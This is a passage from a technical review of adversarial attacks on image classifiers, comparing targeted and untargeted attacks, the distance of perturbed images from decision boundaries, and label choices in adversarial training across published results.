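For SimBA, observing the attack before choosing a target was unnecessary. Its small steps did not change the ranking of the classes, so on ResNet-50 the switch always picked the wrong class with the highest logit on the original image. In a separate comparison, targeting that class from the start succeeded on 79% of images, compared with 80% for OTS. Square Attack changes the ranking more, and a five-iteration start raised its success from 96 to 99 out of 100 images. Most of the benefit therefore comes from committing to a plausible class, which the original logits can identify.

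### Why a margin loss makes the switch unnecessary

An attack that uses the margin loss always pushes up whichever wrong class currently has the highest score. OTS does nearly the same thing, but it picks that class once and keeps it. Tariolle and Yger tested OTS with both cross-entropy and the margin loss by running Square Attack on ResNet-50 with a limit of 15,000 iterations. With cross-entropy, OTS raised the success rate from 85.0% to 98.0%. With the margin loss, the rate was 98.7% with or without OTS.

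They argue that OTS is still useful because a margin loss needs the logits, which an attacker may not see. But an attacker who sees all the probabilities can work out the margin anyway. Softmax divides every $e^{z_c}$ by the same sum, so

$$\ln p_t-\ln p_y=z_t-z_y.$$

Apart from rounding, an attacker loses nothing by seeing probabilities instead of logits, and could use the margin loss. OTS is therefore useful in fewer cases than the paper suggests.

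Neither method accounts for how far away the leading class is, so if OTS switched near the starting point, it would fail in the three-class example as the margin attack does.

### Where the switch did not help

OTS made no significant difference to Bandits on any of the five networks. The largest change was a fall from 49% to 41% on VGG-16. Tariolle and Yger explain this by saying that an estimated gradient already gives the attack a consistent direction. That may be right, but a consistent direction can still lead toward a class the attack cannot reach.

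Tariolle and Yger also found that choosing a target had no significant effect on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks. SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of images and Square Attack on 56% to 70%, whether the attack was untargeted, used OTS or aimed at the oracle class. On the robust ResNet-50, attacks on all but nine or ten images either succeeded within 100 iterations or were still failing at the iteration limit. All three versions failed on nearly the same images. Tariolle and Yger conclude that choosing a target cannot help when an image has no misclassification within reach.

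The experiment is too small to rule out a modest benefit. It used 50 images, so each image accounts for two percentage points. A gain equal to the median that Croce and Hein found for targeted APGD would change the result for about one image here.

### Some classes are harder to reach from any image

The rules so far pick a target for each image separately, but some classes are hard to reach from almost any starting point. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai et al., 2025) shows this with a transfer attack that uses a single perturbation for every image. The attack uses CLIP's gradients to compute a perturbation that pushes images toward a text label such as "hen" and away from the other labels. The perturbed test images are then given to networks whose gradients were not used. The L-infinity budget is 32/255, four times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and an attack succeeds only if the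 network outputs the target label.

The table gives average success rates over seven families of networks.

| CIFAR-100 target | Success | ImageNet target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 93.6% | Hen | 69.7% |
| Tiger | 89.1% | Sombrero | 69.1% |
| Motorcycle | 86.5% | Jeans | 67.0% |
| Cup | 78.7% | Amphibious vehicle | 64.4% |
| Road | 40.5% | Labrador retriever | 23.0% |

On CIFAR-10, every target that Xu and colleagues tried averaged more than 90%. They think the hard classes are ones that networks recognise by robust features, such as colours or low-frequency patterns (broad, gradual changes across the image), which a small perturbation can't easily imitate. They take this explanation from earlier work and do not test it.

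The results for individual networks suggest that "road" and "Labrador retriever" may be hard for different reasons. The attack made the five families of convolutional networks output "road" for only 15% to 27% of images, but it succeeded on 93% for the transformer ViT and 87% for Swin, also a transformer. The difficulty therefore depends on the network as well as the class. These transformers may recognise roads by features closer to those of CLIP, whose image encoder in this attack is also a transformer.

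"Labrador retriever" was a hard target to reach on every family, with success rates between 17% and 39%. But it was among the network's five highest-ranked labels for 63% of images, so the perturbation often raised the target close to first place without getting it there. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and a change that makes a picture look more like a Labrador probably raises the logits of similar breeds too. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about "hen", which competes with labels such as "rooster" and "partridge".

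A targeted success rate for one class may not represent the attack's success on other classes. For their main results, Xu and colleagues used the class numbered 8 in each dataset, which is "bicycle" on CIFAR-100 and "hen" on ImageNet. Each was the easiest of the five targets tested on its dataset. The average success rate over all five is 77.7% on CIFAR-100, 16 percentage points below the rate for class 8, and 58.6% on ImageNet, 11 points below.

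## Where perturbed images land relative to decision boundaries

Papers on adversarial examples often say that a perturbed image lies close to a decision boundary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) describe an attack as bringing the image as close as possible to the boundary. *ROBY* (2020) credits Cao and Gong with finding that an adversarial example lies near a decision boundary.

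A minimum-norm attack produces images close to a decision boundary because its objective is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label. PGD keeps moving the image after the label has changed, so the distance between its images and the boundary in a trained network has to be measured. Natural images are also near a boundary in networks with ordinary training, so whether perturbed images count as close depends on what they are compared with.

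### The nearest boundary after a PGD attack

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measured the distance on CIFAR-10. Their default network, which had seven layers and ordinary training, classified 93.8% of unmodified images correctly, but only 3.9% after PGD. The attack ran for 20 steps with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which they chose because it was the smallest that worked on almost every image. They give the update for both targeted and untargeted attacks but don't say which they used for the distances.

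DeepFool searched for the nearest boundary from each image, and a binary search then located the crossing precisely. The mean L2 distance was 0.37 for adversarial images and 0.27 for natural ones, so the attack left images somewhat farther from a boundary on average. Both figures are upper bounds, averaged for one network. Still, they are evidence against the idea that PGD's images are unusually close to a boundary.

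Roth and colleagues also followed the straight line from each natural image $x$ to its adversarial version $x+\delta$. The points on this line are

$$x(t)=x+t\,\delta,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

The logit of the attack's final label reached the true label's logit at $t=0.43$ on average, so more than half of the line lay beyond that point.

The end point can still be closer to a boundary than half the perturbation's length. A change within 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.74. If the perturbations were close to that length, the line from the natural image to the adversarial one crossed a boundary after about 0.75 and continued for about another 1.0. Yet DeepFool found a boundary only 0.27 from the natural image and 0.37 from the adversarial one, so the line wasn't the shortest path to a boundary from either image. It may meet the boundary at a slant, or the nearest boundary may be with a third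 class.

At this budget, an adversarial image was about 13 times closer to its own original than to any other image in the training or test set. Compared with the distances between images, both natural and adversarial images are very close to a boundary.

Moving an image further in the direction of an untargeted perturbation may never return it to the true class. When Roth and colleagues extended the line to ten times the length of the perturbation, the true class's probability stayed low throughout.

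### When a distance limit misleads

The length of a perturbation can also be a poor guide to how far the original image was from the decision boundary. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) compared the two distances on a 12-layer network that separates CIFAR-10 ships from planes. Because there are only two classes, the choice of target label doesn't affect the comparison. The network took 200 wavelet coefficients per image as input instead of pixels, and its test accuracy was 84%.

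For each image, they searched for the closest point at which the two classes have equal probability. Several optimisers almost always found the same point. For one image, this point was at an L2 distance of 0.178. They then minimised the loss on the label "plane" within an L2 limit of 0.5, which is the kind of search PGD performs. This search returned an image at a distance of 0.494, nearly three times as far away.

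The two directions differed by only 12.7 degrees. If the boundary were flat there, the attack would have crossed it at a distance of about 0.18, with more than 60% of its length on the far side. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary confirm that the line crossed the boundary long before it reached the adversarial image.

A second image was 2.14 from its closest boundary point, so no search within 0.5 could succeed. The two images' distances differ by a factor of 12, but the attack shows only that one image can be moved across a boundary within the limit and the other can't. The 0.494 mostly reflects the tester's chosen limit of 0.5.

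A linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, based on the gradient, was also unreliable. MALT uses the same kind of estimate to rank target classes. The estimate was too small by a factor of about two for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and by a factor of 20 or more for some images farther away. Following the gradient's direction until the label changed worked much better, giving a distance that averaged 1.06 times the shortest one. For 7% of the images, however, this path left the range of valid images before reaching a boundary.

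These results come from a small network with an unusual activation function, and Melamed and colleagues found that robust image networks are much closer to linear. Still, the results are a reason to measure a perturbed image's depth by searching for an actual boundary crossing, as Roth and colleagues did, rather than inferring it from the logit margin and gradient.

### Distances in random directions

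The nearest decision boundary lies in one particular direction from an input, and in most other directions the label changes only much farther away. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports this for unmodified inputs from MNIST and DREBIN, a collection of Android apps that includes malware. The boundary was closest in adversarial directions, farther in directions toward other classes, and farthest in random directions.

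He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, made similar measurements from images that an attack had changed. All their attacks were untargeted. They moved outward from each image in random directions (1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 1,568 for MNIST) until the predicted label changed, and recorded the distance and the new label.

"Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples" compares three attacks that stop in different places. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack with $\kappa=0$ stops just past the boundary, and the fast gradient sign method stops wherever its single step lands. OptMargin, which the paper introduces, looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify both the perturbed image and 19 slightly shifted copies of it.

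He and colleagues also tested the images against a defence by Cao and Gong that classifies 100 random points around an image and takes the most common label. The table gives results for networks with ordinary training. The size of the change is the root mean square (RMS) per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255, averaged over successful attacks.

| Attack | Size of change, CIFAR-10 | Correct after vote, CIFAR-10 | Correct after vote, MNIST |
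|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa=0$ | 0.82 | 71% | 95% |
| OptMargin | 1.13 | 5% | 1% |
| Fast gradient sign | 8.00 | 16% | 16% |

The vote restored the true label for most of the Carlini-Wagner images. In most random directions, these images were very close to the boundary with their original class, as is commonly claimed. OptMargin's changes were only about a third larger than Carlini and Wagner's on CIFAR-10, but they made the vote almost useless. The fast gradient sign method moved images nearly ten times as far as Carlini and Wagner's attack. On CIFAR-10, the vote didn't improve on the 17% of these images that the network classified correctly without it.

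The stopping rule therefore makes a large difference even when the goal stays the same. However, the OptMargin and fast gradient sign images were less stable under random noise than natural images. This does not necessarily contradict Roth and colleagues' result that adversarial images are farther from the nearest boundary, because distance to the nearest boundary and distance to a boundary in a random direction are different measurements.

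(The search on CIFAR-10 moved in steps of 2 on the same RMS scale, more than twice the average Carlini-Wagner perturbation. It is too coarse to show exactly how far past the boundary those images were.)

The labels recorded at the crossings show which classes surround an image. For each image, He and colleagues calculated the share of random directions that led to its most common neighbouring class. This share was especially high for Carlini-Wagner images. The contrast with natural images was weaker on CIFAR-10, where one class also dominated the surroundings of many natural images. OptMargin and fast gradient sign images had a mix of neighbouring classes more like that of natural images. He and colleagues plot an MNIST example in which OptMargin turned an 8 into a 5. The original class was less prominent among the neighbours of this image than among those of the Carlini-Wagner version.

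An image pushed well past the first boundary may therefore end up near other wrong classes. In the three-class example, this is how an untargeted attack moved the image closer to B than to the true class.

### Stable along the gradient, unstable under noise

Roth and colleagues plotted the true class's probability around adversarial images, averaged over many planes. Each plane contained the natural image, its adversarial version and a random direction perpendicular to the line between them. In the averaged plot, the adversarial image lies in a cone-shaped area of low probability, which they call an adversarial cone, with the true class on both sides.

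Adding noise to an adversarial image at first raised the true class's probability faster than that of any other competing class, but never made it the highest, so the cone doesn't mean that noise restores the true label. The detector therefore uses the direction in which the logits move under noise, rather than a change in the label. On the seven-layer network, it flagged 95.0% of PGD images and 0.8% of natural ones.

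An image can be relatively far from the nearest boundary and still be sensitive to noise, because noise moves it in thousands of directions at once. A boundary that curves slightly in each of those directions can be easy to cross.

Suppose the wrong class fills a ball of radius 10 in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, and a perturbed image lies 0.37 inside the surface. The shortest way out is 0.37 long. In the opposite direction, through the centre, the image could move 19.6 before leaving the ball. Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. The noise has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{3072}$, or $55\sigma$, and is almost at right angles to the line through the centre. By Pythagoras, the new distance from the centre is about

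$$\sqrt{9.63^2+3072\,\sigma^2}.$$

This passes 10 when $\sigma$ reaches about 0.049, or 5% of the pixel range. At $\sigma = 0.04$, the noise moves the image outside the ball about once in a thousand tries, and at $\sigma = 0.06$ it does so almost every time.

If the boundary were flat, only the noise component perpendicular to it would matter, and its standard deviation is just $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.06$, the chance of the noise covering the 0.37 to the boundary would be less than one in a billion. The distance to the nearest boundary is the same in both cases. The curvature makes a natural image just outside the ball less likely to cross the boundary, because noise usually carries it farther from the centre.

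The ball is only an illustration, but measured boundaries curve in the same direction. Paiton and colleagues examined boundary points between natural CIFAR-10 images and their adversarial versions. In networks with ordinary training, the mean curvature tended to be negative, meaning the boundary bends away from the natural image and around the wrong class. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter. Paiton and colleagues measured distances from natural images, so their work doesn't provide a newer figure comparable to the 0.37.

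*Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) measures an image's stability under noise by its 0.7-persistence, the largest $\sigma$ up to which at least 70% of noisy copies keep the image's label. For a single flat boundary, the persistence would be about 1.9 times the image's distance to it, whichever side the image is on. So if an adversarial image has much lower persistence than a natural image at a similar distance, the boundary must be curved or other boundaries must be close.

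Most of the attacks were targeted. The L-BFGS attack searches for a small change that lowers the loss on the target label, and the PGD attacks on ImageNet perturbed goldfinch images toward randomly selected labels. The table gives average persistence for some of the networks, and its values are comparable within a row.

| Network | Attack | Natural images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer, strongest regularisation | L-BFGS | 1.92 | 12.22 |
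| MNIST, two hidden layers of 200 units | L-BFGS | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 512 channels | L-BFGS | 0.793 | 0.093 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | PGD | 0.0162 | 0.0050 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | PGD | 0.0145 | 0.0012 |

On the larger networks, adversarial images lose their label at a third to a twelfth of the noise level that natural images withstand. On the one-layer network, adversarial images withstand more noise than natural ones. Bell and colleagues explain that the attack had to change images so much to succeed there that the results were often more stable than natural images. A one-layer network also has little scope for curved boundaries, so curvature can't help noise change the label in the same way.

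They also measured persistence along the line from a goldfinch picture to a version that VGG-16 labelled "indigo bunting". Persistence dropped sharply where the label changed, whereas the values on the two sides of a flat boundary would have been similar. They separately found that lines from test images to adversarial images tend to cross the boundary at a slant, although closer to a right angle than lines between two test images. This slant fits Roth and colleagues' results, in which the attack's path differed from the shortest one.

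### Counting the steps to another label

Another way to measure depth is to attack the perturbed image again and count the gradient steps until its label changes. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) did this with 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-101 with ordinary training. The adversarial images came from a targeted attack of up to 400 steps, and the study then counted the PGD steps needed to reach another, randomly chosen label.

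The adversarial images needed about as many steps as natural ones. The loss may be part of the reason. Standard targeted cross-entropy keeps pushing the target's probability toward 1. Yu and colleagues instead took the network's probabilities for the original image, swapped those of the true label and the target, and made the attack match the result. Their loss therefore did not favor making the network more confident in the target than it had been in the true label. Standard targeted PGD could move images deeper into the target class's region.

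They then added a term to the loss that penalised any change in the network's output under Gaussian noise. After about 100 steps of the attack, its images withstood noise about as well as natural images. From roughly the same point, the attack's images also began to need more steps to reach another label. By step 400 of the attack, the middle 40% of these step counts for adversarial images hardly overlapped with the middle 40% for natural images.

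Natural ImageNet images are both stable under noise and a few gradient steps from another label. Yu and colleagues argue that this combination is hard for an attack to reproduce, because making the image stable requires pushing it deep into the wrong class. In the ball example, a natural image just outside the surface has both properties, while an image inside has to be moved toward the centre to withstand noise. They report that the pattern doesn't hold on CIFAR-10, where their network was much less stable under noise even on natural images.

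A step count isn't a distance, however. It also depends on the gradient, which can become tiny when the network is very confident. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted version of the count took an excessive number of steps on natural images for this reason. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, noticed a related problem in networks that they had trained well beyond the point of lowest test loss. At points not close to a boundary, many gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and the fast gradient sign method became much less effective. (Their main measure estimates how much boundary lies in a region, such as the neighbourhood of the training data, and they don't apply it around adversarial images.)

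Yu and colleagues report running times for a targeted and an untargeted test on ImageNet. The targeted test took 0.40 seconds on a natural image and 1.06 seconds on a PGD image, while the untargeted test took 4.51 and 0.14 seconds, respectively. Both tests run until the label changes or they reach a step limit, so judging by running time, PGD images look farther from a decision boundary than natural images in the targeted test but closer to one in the untargeted test.

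### Comparing targeted and untargeted end points

The table lists the measurements taken from perturbed images in networks with ordinary training. It omits Bell and colleagues' MNIST results and the attacks designed to withstand noise.

| Study | Images | Attack and goal | Where it stops | Measure of depth | Compared with natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | PGD, goal not stated | After 20 steps within 8/255 | L2 distance to nearest boundary | Farther |
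| He and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | Just past the boundary | Distance in random directions | Much closer |
| He and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Fast gradient sign, untargeted | After one full-sized step | Distance in random directions | Closer |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | Swapped probabilities, targeted | After up to 400 steps | Gradient steps to another label | About the same |
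| Bell and colleagues | ImageNet | PGD, targeted | At the end of a fixed-budget run | Noise level that preserves the label | Much less stable |

None of these studies compares the distance to the boundary after targeted and untargeted attacks under the same budget. Comparing rows can't isolate the effect of the attack's goal, because the images, stopping rules and measures also differ.

Yu and colleagues come closest, reporting how often their detector caught targeted and untargeted attacks on ImageNet. Both kinds of attack were also designed to evade the detector, and they apparently had the same L-infinity budget of 0.1. The ranges below cover three learning rates, at a setting where the detector wrongly flags 20% of natural images.

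| Loss | Targeted attack | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 49.0% to 61.2% | 99.4% to 99.7% |
| Margin | 68.8% to 80.9% | 53.8% to 57.6% |

With cross-entropy, the detector catches untargeted attacks far more often than targeted ones, but with the margin loss it catches targeted ones more often. These rates don't show how far the images are from a decision boundary, because the detector flags both images that are too sensitive to noise and images that need too many steps to change label. An image could therefore be flagged for being too close to a boundary or too far from one.

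Targeted attacks may leave images farther from decision boundaries than untargeted attacks do, because a targeted loss should widen the logit margin, while an untargeted cross-entropy loss can leave two wrong classes almost tied. But a larger logit margin doesn't guarantee a larger distance from the boundary in input space.

A direct test would run untargeted and targeted attacks on the same images and network, with the same norm, budget, loss family, number of steps and random starts. It would run the untargeted attack once from each start and the targeted attack for every wrong label, or for a fixed sample of labels on ImageNet. From each successful end point, several minimum-norm attacks would search for the nearest boundary with any class and, separately, for the shortest way back to the true class. An image that ends beside another wrong class could be close to a boundary but far from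 the true class. Recording the logit margin and persistence as well would show whether they rank the end points in the same order.

The comparison should also separate pairs of targeted and untargeted runs that end in the same wrong class from pairs that end in different ones. If the targeted images are farther past the boundary only when the classes differ, the likely cause is the class the attack entered. If they are also farther past it when the classes match, the targeted loss itself moves the image farther from the boundary.

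## Which label to use when training on perturbed images

A network that trains on perturbed images learns from wherever the attack leaves them. The attack's label and stopping point therefore affect the finished network, and not only its test results. Adversarial training is usually written as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Bigr],$$

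where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and the average runs over the training images. The inner maximum is an untargeted attack. In practice, the trainer runs a few PGD steps on each batch of images, updates the weights to lower the loss on the results, and repeats this with the next batch.

This formula uses the true label $y$ twice. The attack moves the image away from $y$, and the weight update trains the network to answer $y$. A trainer can change the label in one place and keep it in the other, for example by pushing a ship image toward "dog" and still training the network to answer "ship".

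When the attack uses a target label, the perturbed image no longer maximises the loss on $y$, which the update minimises. That loss is at most the worst-case loss, so training lowers only a lower bound on the worst case. An untargeted attack has the same limitation when it stops at a local maximum, as in the three-class example.

### Label leaking

In their 2016 ImageNet experiments, Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on batches of 16 unmodified images and 16 images perturbed with one-step attacks. They chose each perturbed image's budget at random, up to 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, because a network trained at one budget became robust only at that budget.

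A network trained on images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, which uses the true label, classified such images much more accurately than unmodified ones. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They believe that the method's single step changes the image so simply and predictably that the network learns to recognise the change and infer the label from it.

A linear classifier with two classes shows how this could happen. The loss gradient points along $w_2-w_1$ for every image of class 1 and along $w_1-w_2$ for every image of class 2. The fast gradient sign method therefore adds one fixed pattern of $\pm\varepsilon$ to all images of class 1 and the opposite pattern to all images of class 2. A network could learn to classify the images from the pattern alone. With a thousand classes and a nonlinear network, the patterns vary more, but they still depend on the true label.

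They count a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack uses the true label but misclassifies it when the attack does not. They found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images in an older MNIST classifier, at a budget of 0.3. The attack caused far more errors than that, which explains why nobody had noticed the leak.

The effect disappeared when they repeated the step several times or used an attack that did not depend on the true label. For one-step attacks, they recommend replacing the true label with the network's own prediction. This leaves the perturbation unchanged on images that the network classifies correctly. On misclassified images, the pattern indicates the network's wrong answer, so the network can't correct its mistake by recognising the pattern.

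They also suggest maximising the cross-entropy between the network's full output on the original image and its output on the perturbed one. TRADES later used essentially this attack, repeated over several steps. *SORA* (2026) describes TRADES as using ten PGD steps to maximise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outputs, with the true label used only in a separate loss on the unmodified image. The divergence equals the cross-entropy minus a term that the perturbation can't change, so the same perturbation maximises both.

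In their final experiments, Kurakin and colleagues used the least likely label as the target of the single-step attack. The table shows the network's accuracy with and without training on the resulting images.

| Training | Test attack | No attack | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One step, least likely | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
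| Adversarial | One step, least likely | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Adversarial | Iterated, least likely | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Adversarial | Iterated, untargeted | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

Changing the label stopped the leak but did not make the network robust to iterated attacks. The trained network loses only about four percentage points of accuracy against the one-step attack, and a budget of 16 does no more damage than a budget of 2. Against iterated attacks, it does little better than the undefended network, and slightly worse when the attack is untargeted.

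*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes the explanation, reporting label leaking even when the attack did not use true labels. It describes the effect as a natural result of one-step training. Over a range of small budgets, a step along the gradient slightly lowered the loss instead of raising it. On this account, the network has learned to have misleading gradients near the original image, which is called gradient masking. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, later work traced most of the apparent robustness from one-step training to gradient masking. Both accounts may be partly right, and under either one, iterated attacks should expose the weakness.

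The number of steps has mattered more than the label. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found severe label leaking and gradient masking on ImageNet with one step of size 16, and switched to a targeted attack with two steps of 8. In 2026, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method. It classified 87.16% of unmodified images correctly, but only 0.01% after 20 steps of PGD. When trained with PGD, the same network classified 82.00% of unmodified images and 45.80% of attacked images correctly.

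Kurakin and colleagues had also tried training on iterated attacks, without success. Mądry and colleagues later succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Kannan and colleagues extended the method to ImageNet, using 53 machines, while developing Adversarial Logit Pairing.

### Stopping the attack early

An iterated attack can carry an image well past the boundary, but the image keeps its original label in training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* that this can ruin training. They illustrate the problem with two classes of points in a plane and ten steps of PGD. From the sixth step on, many perturbed points lie far across the boundary, among the unmodified points of the other class. The classifier then has to give different labels to points in the same place. They call this problem cross-over mixture.

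The plane example doesn't apply literally to images. A perturbed point can land on the other class's data only if the two classes are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, and Roth and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images are much farther apart than the usual budget of 8/255.

Zhang and colleagues accept that the mixture may not appear in pixels, so they look for it inside the network. They trained an eight-layer network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the outputs of its seventh layer. After all 20 steps of PGD, the two classes overlapped heavily, but when PGD stopped at the first mistake, they stayed mostly apart. The eighth layer classifies images from the seventh layer's outputs, so an image misclassified by a wide margin has to resemble the other class there. The plot therefore confirms that full PGD pushes images well past the decision boundary, but it doesn't show that this harms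 training.

Their method, Friendly Adversarial Training, keeps the true label in both places and changes when the attack stops:

1. Before each step, the attack checks the label that the network gives the perturbed image.
2. If the label is still correct, the attack takes an ordinary PGD step.
3. Once the label is wrong, the attack takes up to $\tau$ more steps and then stops.
4. It stops after $K$ steps in any case.

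With $\tau=0$, the attack stops at the first mistake, and with $\tau=K$ it is ordinary PGD. An image that the network never misclassifies receives all $K$ steps, so the rule weakens only the attacks that succeed. As the network improves, the attack needs more steps to cause a mistake, so the training images become harder without a preset schedule. Zhang and colleagues observed that the average number of gradient calculations per image rose gradually.

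The rule approximates an optimisation problem. Among the perturbed images whose loss on the true label exceeds their loss on the predicted label by at least $\rho$, the method looks for the one with the lowest loss on the true label. With cross-entropy, this condition is

$$\max_c z_c(x')-z_y(x')\ge\rho,$$

so $\rho$ is a required lead in logits, much like $\kappa$ in Carlini and Wagner's attack. Zhang and colleagues treat $\tau$ times the step size as an approximation to $\rho$. This is loose, since one is a distance in pixel values and the other a difference in logits.

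They argue that robust accuracy counts a misclassified image as one error, however high its loss. An upper bound on the error rate can therefore use the lowest loss among the misclassified perturbations, plus $\rho$, which makes it tighter than the bound based on the highest loss. Minimising a tighter bound doesn't guarantee a more robust network, so the case for the method still depends on experiments.

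The table gives their 2020 results on CIFAR-10. The first three rows are for one wide residual network, and the last three are for a slightly deeper one. "CW" is PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss.

| Training attack | Unmodified images | PGD, 20 steps | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PGD | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Early-stopped, budget 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Early-stopped, budget 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
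| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| TRADES, early-stopped, 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| TRADES, early-stopped, 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |

At a budget of 8/255, early stopping adds about two percentage points on unmodified images and changes robust accuracy by less than one point. With the larger budget, early-stopped training loses that gain and raises robust accuracy by about four points under PGD, but by only two under the CW attack. For TRADES, the larger budget barely raises robust accuracy under CW. Zhang and colleagues took the full-strength results from earlier papers, so differences in training could explain some of these gaps.

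In separate experiments, accuracy on unmodified images fell steadily as $\tau$ increased, while robust accuracy stopped improving at a $\tau$ of about 2. For comparison, the robust CIFAR-10 networks in *VanillaBench* (2026) score between 82% and 94% on unmodified images and between 27% and 64% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

### The case for full-strength attacks

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation in the allowed region can cause. If the attack found a unique maximum exactly, the gradient of the loss there would also be the gradient of the worst-case loss, and a small weight update against it would reduce the worst-case loss. If the attack stops early, the update may not do this, because it may correct the network just past the old boundary and leave an error further out. However, the next attack starts again on the updated network and can go further before it stops.

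The 2020 tests don't show whether early stopping reduces robustness. Going from 20 to 100 steps of untargeted PGD lowered the robust accuracy of early-stopped training at 8/255 by less than a point, from 46.13% to 45.31%, but targeted attacks often find errors that untargeted ones miss. Zhang and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which appeared in the same year.

PGD results can overstate robustness. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2024) lists results for Customized Adversarial Training, a related method that adjusts both the budget and the label for each training image. Its robust accuracy is 73.38% under PGD but 34.78% under AutoAttack, a stronger test. The accuracy of standard adversarial training drops only from 54.46% to 51.52%. The paper cites an earlier finding that Customized Adversarial Training suffers from obfuscated gradients, which mislead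 the attack. Friendly Adversarial Training may not have this problem, but agreement among a few PGD tests doesn't rule it out.

Training with weaker attacks can also lower accuracy under PGD. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir trained on perturbed images drawn at random, with a preference for high loss and small L2 distance, rather than on the worst image PGD could find. Accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images was about the same as with PGD training, at 82.44%, but accuracy under PGD fell from 45.80% to 32.53%. The drop may come partly from the change of norm, since their attack had no L-infinity limit. Robustness to random perturbations, which was their goal, did improve.

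Making the training attack stronger than the test attack does little to improve robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that using a budget of 10/255 late in training with a method called ReBAT raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 50.91% but lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 82.09% to 77.57%.

Recent work also gives some support to the idea that certain training images do harm. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) argues that images the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence cause both the collapse of one-step training and the loss of accuracy on unmodified images. That fits Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis, but it doesn't show that stopping PGD early is the right solution.

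### A separate label for perturbed images

A trainer can change the label for images in the other class's region instead of keeping images out of it. One option is a soft label, which spreads some of the probability over other classes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes earlier work that links training on the true label alone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls as training continues. That earlier work makes soft labels from the network's own predictions.

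Levi and Kontorovich give the perturbed images of each class their own label. A CIFAR-10 network therefore has 20 outputs, and a perturbed ship is labeled "adversarial ship" instead of "ship". At test time, the network takes the higher output of each pair, so either answer counts as "ship". During training, the attack targets a random label from the 18 that belong to other classes. An untargeted attack could instead move a ship toward "adversarial ship", which would not be an error.

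They expect each of the 20 regions to have a simpler boundary than a region that has to hold both kinds of image. Their theoretical argument uses the VC dimension $V$, which measures how complex a set of classifiers is. With $n$ training images and $k$ classes, the gap between training error and true error is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{V+\ln(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

except with probability $\delta$. Doubling the number of classes adds only $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the numerator, while simpler boundaries might halve $V$. They present this only as a plausibility argument, because it assumes perturbations fixed in advance, whereas a real attack adapts to the network.

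On CIFAR-10, their network classified 95.01% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 95.43% for ordinary training and ten points more than standard adversarial training. Its robust accuracy under PGD was 54.61%, which matches standard adversarial training, but under AutoAttack it was 40.08%, 11 points below standard adversarial training. Levi and Kontorovich think this is because PGD produced the images for the extra classes. The network may have learned to recognise the traces PGD leaves, as Kurakin and colleagues' network did with the single-step attack, and other attacks leave different traces.

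Changing the weight of the perturbed images in the loss shifts the balance between accuracy on unmodified images and accuracy under AutoAttack. When the perturbed images had eight times the weight, accuracy was 92.56% on unmodified images and 45.91% under AutoAttack.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks during training

Levi and Kontorovich also compared targeted and untargeted training attacks in three methods, changing nothing else. This is the most direct comparison of the two for training. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

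| Training method | Training attack | Unmodified images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Untargeted | 85.10% | 51.52% |
| Standard | Random target | About 88% | 45.94% |
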